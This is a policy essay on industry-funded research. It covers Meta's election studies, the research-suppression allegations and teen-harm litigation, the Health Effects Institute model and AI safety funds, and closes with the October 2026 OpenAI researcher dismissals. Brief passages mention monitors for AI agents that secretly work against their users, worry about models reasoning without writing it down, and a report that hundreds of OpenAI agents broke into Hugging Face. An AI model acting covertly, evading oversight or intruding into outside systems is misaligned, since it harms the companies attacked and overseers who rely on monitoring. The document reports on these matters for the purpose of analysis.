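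The experiments also can't measure how years on Facebook had already affected participants. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good. A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, gives some support to this concern. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, the experiment involved nearly 5,000 users and found that turning on the platform's algorithm shifted opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. If Facebook works the same way, removing its algorithm for three months would change little even if the algorithm had changed people's views years earlier. X's algorithm may behave differently from Facebook's, though.

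### "Independence by permission"

Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but that other companies and universities should not copy the arrangement. He described the academics' independence as "independence by permission" from Meta.

His reasons mostly concern which experiments Meta allowed, rather than publication. Some academics wanted to design new versions of the feed and test whether any reduced polarization or helped people spot falsehoods. Meta refused, so they could only study changes such as reordering the feed or having people leave the platform for a while. Meta may well have ruled out the experiment that would have been most useful to a regulator.

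The academics also depended on Meta to tell them which data existed. For one paper, they asked for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher said that the team could have used network data, and that another group on the project was working with a different kind. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a lack of candour. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. The academics may therefore have received nearly all the data they requested without knowing what else they could have requested.

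Meta also influenced the order of the papers. The team planned 17, and Meta's researchers recommended starting with the experiments, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There were good reasons to agree, since experiments were quicker to analyse and prestigious journals like them. But as a result, the first headlines said Facebook had not polarized anybody, while a broad study of how information travels on the platform was delayed. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists only six papers by December 2024, after the next presidential election.

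As one of their safeguards, the academics refused Meta's money. They could do so because their universities could pay for research assistants and a public relations firm. This safeguard would be hard to apply in poorer countries, where many researchers could not cover those expenses.

The project's defenders can answer that there would have been no study without Meta's permission. Wagner agreed that the academics could not have written these papers any other way. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* explains that this problem is worse than in older industries because academics who study drugs, tobacco or food can often produce their own data, whereas platforms have exclusive control of theirs. Wagner wanted new rules that would give outsiders more data and protect company researchers who speak openly about what they know.

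### The changes nobody registered

A year after the first papers appeared, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had altered the feed while the academics were studying it. Around the 2020 election, Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, which affected the ordinary feed used as the comparison.

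Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news articles from over a thousand outlets. The share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first feed, and the emergency measures could explain much of that gap.

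For every 100 untrustworthy items in the newest-first feed, the ordinary feed had about 59. If the emergency measures removed 24% of the untrustworthy items that would otherwise have appeared in the ordinary feed, it would normally have had about 78, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This rough calculation probably corrects too much, because the experiment had been running for almost six weeks before the drop began on 3 November. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently, so no exact correction is possible.

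Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their original paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results, and Facebook had said publicly in November 2020 that it was taking temporary steps against election misinformation. But a reader of the paper could easily have assumed that the "ordinary" feed was the one people see in an ordinary month. The public still does not know exactly when most of the 63 measures applied or what each one did.

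The criticism damages Clegg's interpretation more than it damages the experiment. Guess and colleagues correctly reported what happened when they changed the feed in late 2020, but results from Facebook's emergency feed are weak evidence about the effects of its normal one. The problem affects the study by Nyhan and colleagues less, because both of its groups presumably had the emergency measures.

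The academics had to follow a plan they registered in advance, but Meta could change its product at any time. Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company could improve its algorithm during a study and change it back afterwards. They did not accuse Meta of doing this, and stopping false claims about an election is a good enough reason for the measures. Still, a future agreement should require the company to give researchers a dated log of major changes. Such a log would be even more necessary in a study of a chatbot's users, because AI companies update their models often.

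### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in 2021, copied thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors. On one slide from a 2019 presentation, Facebook's researchers wrote that the company made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

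Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image issues. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems on the same slide, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The correction was fair, and many people who quoted the slide left it out. But a third of the girls with body image issues could still be a very large number. The slide summarised what teenagers said about themselves, so it couldn't prove that Instagram had helped or hurt them.

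Researchers had made the slide for colleagues who design products, and a quick survey with a blunt headline works well for that purpose. When the slide became public, people read the headline as an admission by the company. Any manager at Meta who followed the news that autumn could see that a rough study might do as much damage as a careful one if it was alarming enough.

### Allegations that Meta stopped or edited research

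In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on virtual reality. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had told his team to delete a recording in which a German teenager described strangers sexually propositioning his younger brother in one of Meta's virtual worlds.

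Meta denied suppressing research and said its accusers had selected a few documents to fit a false story. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its virtual reality division, on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. But the complaint was about what lawyers did to particular studies, which the total does not show. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) cites leaked documents in which Meta staff raised concerns as early as 2017 about children lying about their age to use virtual reality products.

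That November, Reuters reported a second allegation, from a court filing by American school districts. In 2020, Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen had asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to the filing, those who stopped felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and Meta then ended the project instead of publishing it or investigating further. Meta said it ended the project because the method was flawed. Its staff had suggested that negative press coverage of Facebook influenced the participants' answers.

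This objection is reasonable, since people know when they have stopped using Facebook and may report feeling better because they expect to. But the election study had the same weakness, because it also paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram. Its economists published the effects on mood in 2025. People who stayed off Facebook for the six weeks before the election improved by 0.06 standard deviations on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who had left for only one week. The effect was small but unfavourable to Meta.

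In the same year, Meta was involved in two studies with similar designs and the same flaw. The study in which academics had the final say was published, while the public learned of the other from a lawsuit. One pair of studies can't prove that the rules about who had the final say made the difference, especially when the account of one comes from people suing Meta, but it is the clearest comparison available between the two ways of running research at one company.

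### What the courts have done with it

One allegation in the lawsuits over young people's mental health is that Meta designed its apps to keep minors hooked despite knowing from its own researchers that the apps were harmful (Bansal, 2026, *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*). The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* notes that internal documents showing awareness of addiction risks have come out at the trials.

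A Los Angeles jury accepted a version of this argument in March 2026. It found that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*). The verdict doesn't show which documents persuaded the jurors, who also heard about features such as infinite scroll that anyone can see without a leak.

These are the main outcomes for Meta up to the end of October 2026:

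| Case | Outcome | Meta's answer |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, on children's safety | A jury set a $375 million penalty in March, and a judge added $567 million in August | Disagrees with the verdict and is appealing |
| Los Angeles, brought by a woman of 20 | The jury awarded $6 million and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility | Appealed in July, after the judge refused a new trial |
| A Kentucky school district | Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google settled in May for a combined $27 million | Settled before trial |
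| 29 states, in federal court in Oakland | A judge approved a settlement in August, worth $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion over ten years | Denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing |
| Los Angeles, brought by two teenagers | Meta settled with both in October | Says it stands by its record |

Meta's main scientific defence is that nobody has established that social media addiction exists. Its lawyers noted that the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is social media addiction real?* (2026). They also argued that the evidence of its products' benefits for older adolescents is as strong as the evidence of possible harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported that, after the Los Angeles verdict, Meta said teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".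 These are respectable positions in a field where experts disagree, but they would be easier to believe if Meta had published more of its own evidence.

The Oakland trial ended in a settlement before its fifth day. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) counts 52 attorneys general who joined, from states, territories and the District of Columbia. Together with a separate deal with Texas, the settlement could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026). Florida still plans to go to trial, and thousands of individuals and school districts still have claims against Meta and other companies. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026). That case was about data privacy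 and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day by default and bans misleading statements by Meta about its safety features. It also creates an independent auditor with "expansive access to information and resources", according to the announcement quoted in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor together, and the public will get summaries of the auditor's reports, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*. The auditor's task is to check whether Meta makes the promised changes. A study of whether those changes leave teenagers any better off would be more useful to other governments.

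### Does Meta now study less?

An internal study is evidence of what a company knew, so the risk of exposure gives the company a reason to do less research. Not knowing is only a partial defence, because a company can also be negligent if it didn't know what a careful company should have known. But lawyers would usually rather argue about that than explain alarming findings. They can also ask researchers to send findings through the legal department. US law keeps requests for legal advice confidential, so a company may try to use this privilege to keep a study from plaintiffs. When the Oakland judge approved the settlement, she raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

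Meta could instead have concluded that it should publish its research promptly and fix the problems it found. That would remove one kind of claim, because the states accused Meta of hiding risks as well as creating them, and a company can hardly be guilty of hiding a study it has published. But publishing would also give evidence to anyone suing over the design itself, and the fixes might reduce the time people spend on the app. Not doing the research avoids all of these risks, at least until somebody else does it.

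There is good evidence that Meta is now harder for outsiders to study. Bagchi and colleagues noted in 2024 that their dataset from Meta had not been updated since 2022. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* points out that Meta arranged no research partnership for the 2024 election. In August 2024, Meta also closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics had used to follow popular posts.

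Haugen's disclosures probably strengthened Meta's existing reluctance to give researchers access. In early August 2021, about six weeks before the first articles based on her documents, Facebook removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were collecting political advertisements without its permission. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* reports this and cites a former overseer of CrowdTangle who said he left because Facebook was unwilling to spend money on studying how its main products affect people. Meta may also have restricted access for other reasons, such as privacy law and cost.

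There is much less evidence about in-house research. Sattizahn and Savage saw firsthand the change they described, but they worked on virtual reality and could not speak for all of Meta. Meta reported approving nearly 180 studies, but there is no earlier figure for comparison, and the total does not include proposals it rejected or questions researchers decided not to raise. In the next settlement, regulators could ask for a yearly list of proposed studies with the decision on each, which would show whether research on harm had declined.

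### The record on the seven conditions

Meta gave the election researchers stronger publication rights than staff at any other company had, but it still controlled the data and which experiments they could run. Meta's own researchers had access to the data but did not have the same publication rights.

| Condition | The 2020 election study | Meta's internal research on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | The academics answered to their universities. Their Meta co-authors remained employees. | Researchers report to company managers. |
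| Power to stop publication | Meta could not block a result, but could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. | Meta decides. Former staff say lawyers edited and vetoed studies, which Meta denies. |
| Security of money | Meta paid for a study of one election and did not repeat it in 2024. | The work depends on the company's budget. |
| Access to data | The academics could check code and results, but did not hold individual users' records. | Strong, though staff say lawyers limited what they could collect and keep. |
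| Route to decisions | Weak. Wagner thought the papers came too late to bring major changes before the 2024 election. | Unclear. The states alleged that Meta knew of risks and hid them. |
| Separation from lobbying | The academics had their own press team and refused to meet Meta's. Clegg still promoted his own interpretation. | Weak, if the accounts of lawyers' involvement are right. |
| Protection of staff | University jobs protected the academics. Meta's researchers had no comparable protection. | Haugen, Sattizahn and Savage all spoke publicly after they had left. |

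## Research that companies fund and others run

The academics in Meta's election study refused the company's money, but most researchers need somebody to pay them. As a common compromise, companies pay into a fund that other people run. The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a Boston nonprofit that studies air pollution, has worked this way since 1980 and has published results unfavorable to its industry sponsors. AI companies have more recently set up funds for outside research, but outsiders can see much less of how those funds choose studies and what happens to the results.

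### How the Health Effects Institute works

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates vehicle exhaust, founded the Health Effects Institute (HEI) together with the motor vehicle industry, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). Traditionally, EPA pays about half of HEI's budget and the industry pays the other half. Each side had reason to doubt a study that the other had paid for. The companies also needed health research because the Clean Air Act has, since 1977, barred vehicle pollution controls that create an unreasonable health risk of their own. HEI's first chairman, Archibald Cox, was known for resisting pressure. As Watergate prosecutor, he had refused to drop his demand for White House tapes, and President Nixon had him fired for it.

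Health Effects Institute's *HEI's Research and Review Processes* sets out how a study proceeds:

1. HEI writes a five-year plan after consulting its sponsors, other organisations and scientists.
2. A Research Committee picks a topic and invites applications. An outside panel judges their scientific quality, the committee recommends the best, and the board of directors makes the final decision.
3. The Research Committee follows the study until the researchers submit their final report, and then has nothing more to do with it.
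4. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, evaluates the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
5. HEI publishes the report and the commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative.

Sponsors can influence the plan, but they take no part in selecting, overseeing or evaluating studies.

HEI has two committees because people who chose a study and supervised it for years are inclined to think it went well. The commentary also lets HEI deal with a flawed paper without suppressing it. Under HEI's rules, Google could have published "Stochastic Parrots" with a commentary listing the research its managers thought the paper ignored, and readers could have decided how much that mattered.

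The promise to publish everything matters most when a result costs a sponsor money. In 2022 HEI published a study of 68.5 million older Americans that found a higher risk of death even where fine-particle pollution was below the legal limit. The EPA was reviewing that limit at the time, according to RNRF's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below* (2022), so the finding supported stricter rules when they were a real possibility.

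### Two studies that industry wanted checked

HEI's best-known project grew out of a dispute over other people's research. In 1993 a Harvard team published the Six Cities study, which had followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the city with the most fine particles than in the city with the least. Fine particles are less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across and come largely from burning fuel. Two years later, a study of 552,138 people recruited by the American Cancer Society found a 17% difference in death rates between the most and least polluted cities.

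In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. The limits would be expensive for fossil-fuel power plants, and critics attacked the Harvard work as "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. Releasing the data would have broken the promise to thousands of participants, but withholding it made the researchers look as if they were hiding something.

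In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to reanalyse its data, and the American Cancer Society later did the same. According to an EPA summary, the agency, Congress and industry all wanted HEI to do it. They had reason to accept HEI as a referee because both the regulator and an affected industry funded it, and it had already reanalysed a group of studies on pollution and daily deaths. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes another reason, which was the great care it took over whom it appointed.

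A panel of nine experts supervised the work. HEI excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the two studies, but did not automatically exclude scientists who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of evidence. Their presence made it much harder for industry to dismiss a result that confirmed the original findings.

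Thirteen teams applied to do the analysis. The panel checked them for conflicts of interest, such as research meant to support one side's position, close collaboration with the original researchers, or involvement in writing the EPA's scientific review. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. HEI also set up an advisory board with members from industry, government and nongovernmental organisations, and invited public comment on the analysis plan.

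It took until March 1998 to agree on access to the data. Under a written agreement, the original researchers still owned their records, and Krewski's team had to keep them on secure computers. HEI could show the new analysis to its reviewers in confidence. The original researchers could answer technical questions and publish comments at the end of the report, but could not do any of the reanalysis.

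### What the reanalysis found

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, none of which changed the results much. For the Six Cities study, the team estimated a relative risk of 1.28, meaning that death rates were 28% higher in the most polluted city than in the least. The original estimate was 1.26. For the Cancer Society study, the team's estimate was 1.18, compared with the original 1.17. The team could not audit that study's pollution data, so it built a new dataset from historical measurements and got essentially the same result.

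The team then tested other explanations. It adjusted for differences in exercise, lung function and marital status, and for features of each city such as income and the number of hospital beds. Most of these adjustments made little difference, but a few results complicated the picture:

- The link between fine particles and deaths became weaker when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant from burning fuel.
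- In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the general fall in pollution during the study, though it remained statistically significant.
- Nearby cities tend to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so 154 cities provide less evidence than 154 unrelated places would. Correcting for this also reduced the estimated effect.
- The effect seemed larger among people who had not finished high school.

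The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the extra deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind can establish a cause. Neither the EPA nor the companies reviewed the text before publication.

The EPA could cite the report as confirmation of the main result, and a coal company could cite it to point out that particles were not the only possible cause. I think the mixed findings made the confirmation more believable, because they showed that HEI had looked for problems and published the ones it found.

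The political argument continued after the report. Many later studies supported the findings, according to Harvard Chan School's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years*, but in 2018 the EPA itself proposed to restrict its use of research whose underlying data were not public. A judge threw out the final version of that rule in 2021. The reanalysis had answered whether the Harvard team's calculations were right, but people who objected to confidential data in principle, or to the regulations themselves, had no reason to drop their objections.

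The reanalysis also took more than three years from Harvard's request to publication in July 2000. That was quick enough for air pollution policy, since the EPA planned to review its limits by 2002. An equally careful check of how one chatbot affects its users might come out after the company had replaced the model several times. This kind of reanalysis would be better suited to questions that stay relevant for longer, such as whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer young people.

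### Criticisms and falling reserves

Sponsors have some influence on which questions HEI studies, because it consults them about its five-year plan. Most descriptions of HEI's safeguards also come from HEI, although Congress had its auditors, the GAO, examine the safeguards early on. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) considered the institute's internal controls, the credibility of its research and whether it was reducing disputes.

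HEI's research on oil and gas raises a more specific concern. Its supporters include ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association. Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 21 peer reviewers for the energy programme, one of whom works for an ExxonMobil company and another for the trade association. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that sponsors don't evaluate research. HEI did publish the reviewers' names, and these two were a small minority. One of the programme's 2025 studies also found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around the sites it examined, which is not a finding an oil company would want. Still, HEI depends on its reputation for impartiality, and it could find two reviewers who don't work for its sponsors.

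HEI's finances are a more immediate problem. Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding from the EPA and vehicle makers as typically "balanced", but the latest accounts look different:

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3m | $2.2m |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4m | $5.1m |
| Industry contributions | $5.3m | $5.3m |
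| All revenue | $13.0m | $13.3m |
| All spending | $15.2m | $15.7m |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $8.4m | $5.9m |

The EPA's total payments rose, but its grants for HEI's original work on air pollution fell by almost half. If all the industry money went to that work, the EPA's share of the joint funding fell from 45% to 30%. Some of the industry money may have gone to energy research instead, which would make the drop smaller. HEI also spent $2.5 million more than it received. At that rate, its net assets would run out in a little over two years.

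The EPA made a new award towards HEI's plan for 2025 to 2030, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks government grants. But the agency has since moved staff from its research office, one of HEI's listed sponsors, to elsewhere in the agency. ECOS (2026), an association of state environmental agencies, lists the EPA's science account at $744 million for 2026. The White House asked for $508 million for 2027, and a House subcommittee proposed $528 million. HEI's share isn't clear from these totals, but they show that a government is not always a steadier funder than an industry.

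### Three funds for AI research

The AI Safety Fund resembles HEI more than the other AI funds do, because competing companies pay into it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, started it in October 2023 with several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the total at more than $10 million, which is less than HEI spends in a year.

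The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund at first. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called Meridian the fund's "independent administrator". In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. There is no sign that the companies wanted this, but the fund lost its main structural protection, because the companies' own association now manages grants for research on their products.

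In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a rigorous review but does not name the reviewers or specify whether the Forum or its members can delay or stop a paper. Almost all the grants fund technical work. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly work against their users' aims. A University of Toronto project on how penalties might regulate groups of AI agents is probably the closest to policy research. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped" projects, which seems to leave little room for a question like how governments should tax automation.

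The fund helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio finished in 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. The test asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Regulators could use that result to justify restrictions on the companies that helped pay for the test. But the companies also needed such a test for their own safety checks, so this funding doesn't show how the fund would treat a study that was no use to them.

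Anthropic's Economic Futures Program is closer to policy research but has a single sponsor. The company launched it in June 2025 and offered grants of up to $50,000 for studies of how AI affects work and the economy. That is enough for a survey or a few months of a research assistant's time, but not for following thousands of workers for years. Anthropic chooses the projects, and it is unclear whether the company can review papers before publication. In October 2025, it published policy ideas from economists and other researchers, including a tax on the text that AI models generate. Such a tax would fall directly on Anthropic, though the company published the ideas for discussion and did not endorse them.

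The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more money. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. Two months later it announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Recipients could spend the money as they liked, so the Foundation did not approve individual studies. Many recipients were community organisations, and little of the money was for policy research.

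If the Foundation began to fund policy research on a large scale, its independence from OpenAI would matter a great deal. When the Foundation promised $25 billion, nearly all its directors also sat on the company's board, and it owned about 26% of the company. A study that reduced OpenAI's value would therefore also reduce the Foundation's wealth, whereas HEI has no shares in Ford. OpenAI's separate grants to economists come from the company itself, so they have the same conflict in a simpler form.

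### What a sponsor's money does to the results

The best evidence on the funding effect comes from medicine, where thousands of studies address similar questions and report comparable results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsors. Sponsored studies were more likely to find that the product worked (risk ratio 1.27) and to reach a favourable conclusion (1.34). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 sponsored ones did.

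Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual measures of quality, such as assigning patients to treatments at random, and somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The bias probably comes from decisions that those measures don't cover. A company can compare its drug with a weak competitor, use a low dose of the competitor, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results, which suggests that some of the bias enters when people write up the findings.

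Some of the difference may not be due to bias. Companies try to avoid paying for large trials of drugs they expect to fail, so their trials should succeed more often. This effect can't be fully separated from bias in the review, and a reader of a single sponsored trial can't tell which one explains its result.

There are no comparable ratios for policy research on AI, and there is little evidence on the institutes that produce it. It is harder to tell whether a policy paper favours its funder than whether a drug beat its competitor, because a paper such as OpenAI's 2023 study of jobs exposed to AI can be both alarming and good publicity. Still, policy researchers have at least as much freedom as drug companies to choose convenient comparisons and emphasise convenient results. They seldom register their plans in advance, and their work gets far less scrutiny than regulators give a drug trial.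 I expect the funding effect to be no smaller in policy research, although it may be less consistent in direction.

A body like HEI also needs reviewers who are independent of the companies, and there may be few of them in AI. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) examined the funding of computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Among AI professors whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Including earlier jobs at these companies and support during graduate school raised the share above 80%. The figures are several years old and cover only four elite universities. They show that the professors had financial ties to the companies, but not whether the money changed anyone's findings.

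A rule against all company ties would exclude most of the people who understand the technology. HEI had a similar problem with scientists who knew the Harvard researchers, and it considered how close and how recent each connection was. An AI fund could do the same and also recruit economists, lawyers and statisticians who have never needed a technology company's money.

### What pooled money fixes

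Pooling funds helps most by limiting the power of any single sponsor. HEI's 2025 report lists 19 vehicle and engine companies. If they shared all industry contributions equally, each would provide about 2% of the institute's revenue, so none could do much damage by leaving in anger. By contrast, Anthropic could end its Economic Futures Program on its own. Pooling also spreads the cost, which helps with the free-riding described earlier, and makes a finding less embarrassing for any one company when the study covers them all.

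Pooling money from several companies does not protect research from an interest they all share. In 1954 American tobacco companies founded a joint research body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Outside scientists chose many of its grants, and it paid for a lot of respectable biology. But industry lawyers picked some projects, and the companies cited the council's work as a sign that the link between smoking and cancer was still an open question. Like HEI, the council had several sponsors and an expert committee. Unlike HEI, it did not get half its funding from a regulator, and its purpose was to help the companies.

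This would be less likely to happen to an AI fund if a government or independent foundations paid a large share and had an equal say in the research plan. The AI Safety Fund's philanthropic donors could in principle play that role, but they have no publicly described power over how the Forum spends the money. Regulators also would not need to wait for such a fund's results. The EPA set its limits in 1997 without waiting for the reanalysis, which then informed the next review.

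Access to data is the most serious problem that funding does not solve. Harvard and the American Cancer Society held the health records used to study air pollution, a national index recorded the deaths, and anyone with the right equipment could measure the air. If vehicle makers had controlled this evidence, HEI's two committees would have had very little to review.

AI companies are in roughly that position, because they hold the records of how people use their models. Outsiders can survey workers or study payroll data, which may be better for some questions. But without company records, even a fund with excellent rules would have to leave out many of the questions for which company research is most needed.

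The agreement that HEI negotiated in 1998 offers a practical model. Suppose five AI companies and a government agency paid for a study of junior office jobs. The companies could keep ownership of their records, as Harvard did, while outside analysts worked on secure computers and independent reviewers checked the results confidentially. Each company could publish its objections in the final report but could not remove a finding. Anthropic's pilot with three outside groups followed part of this model but did not provide individual records.

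A new fund could ask its members to contribute records as well as money. Because these companies are so rich, their records would be more valuable than their money, and probably harder to obtain. Harvard agreed to let outsiders check its data only after Congress, industry and the EPA had all pressed it to. AI companies may need similar pressure, or a law, before they share their records.

### The record on the seven conditions

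| Condition | Health Effects Institute | AI Safety Fund | Economic Futures Program | OpenAI Foundation grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Researchers answer to expert committees and an independent board. | Grantees deal with the companies' industry body. | Grantees deal with Anthropic. | Recipients run their own organisations. |
| Power to stop publication | Sponsors have none. HEI publishes all findings with a commentary. | No public rule. | Unclear. | Little occasion for a veto, since grants are unrestricted. |
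| Security of money | Many sponsors, but EPA air pollution grants have fallen and reserves are shrinking. | More than $10m, most of it probably committed. | Small grants from one company. | Very large promised sums, tied to the company's value. |
| Access to data | Mostly data that sponsors do not control. | No general right to company records. | No general right to company records. | None described. |
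| Route to decisions | Strong. The EPA uses the research when it sets limits. | Developers can use the tests it pays for. | Anthropic publishes and discusses policy ideas. | Weak for policy, which is not the main purpose. |
| Separation from lobbying | Strong on paper, though oil industry staff have reviewed some energy research. | Weaker since the Forum took over management. | One company picks both the studies and its own policy positions. | The Foundation and the company share most directors. |
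| Protection of staff | Researchers keep their university jobs, but may want another grant. | Grantees work elsewhere, but may want another grant. | Grantees work elsewhere, but may want another grant. | Recipients employ their own staff, but may want another grant. |

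## The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026 and protection for staff who speak

Researchers employed by an AI company have much less job protection than professors when their findings annoy the company, as Meta's and Google's staff discovered. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. They deny it, and two of them believe they were fired for their safety work. Existing law would give most policy researchers little help in a similar dispute, because it mainly protects people who report crimes or catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

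### Exit agreements and open letters

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also prohibited disclosing that it existed. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. The company dropped it and released most former staff from their promises. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had given up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

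The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The group asked companies to give up agreements that ban criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

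Two years later, employees were less cautious. In July 2026, staff at the major AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace AI development and calling for an international effort to slow it, so that safety research could catch up. In a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed, which she guessed was 8 to 10% of all employees at frontier companies. In September, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei endorsed the idea of pacing. This made it safer for staff to argue for a slowdown in general, but did not settle what they could tell outsiders about their own company's plans.

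### How the dismissals happened

Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang was a co-author. All three worried that companies would build models that did more of their reasoning without writing it down.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it before he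 sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets. Although Balesni was a technical researcher, this was policy research, because he was working out what rule the whole industry should adopt.

That summer OpenAI also let METR investigate how hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on Slack and on Signal, an encrypted app. People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access.

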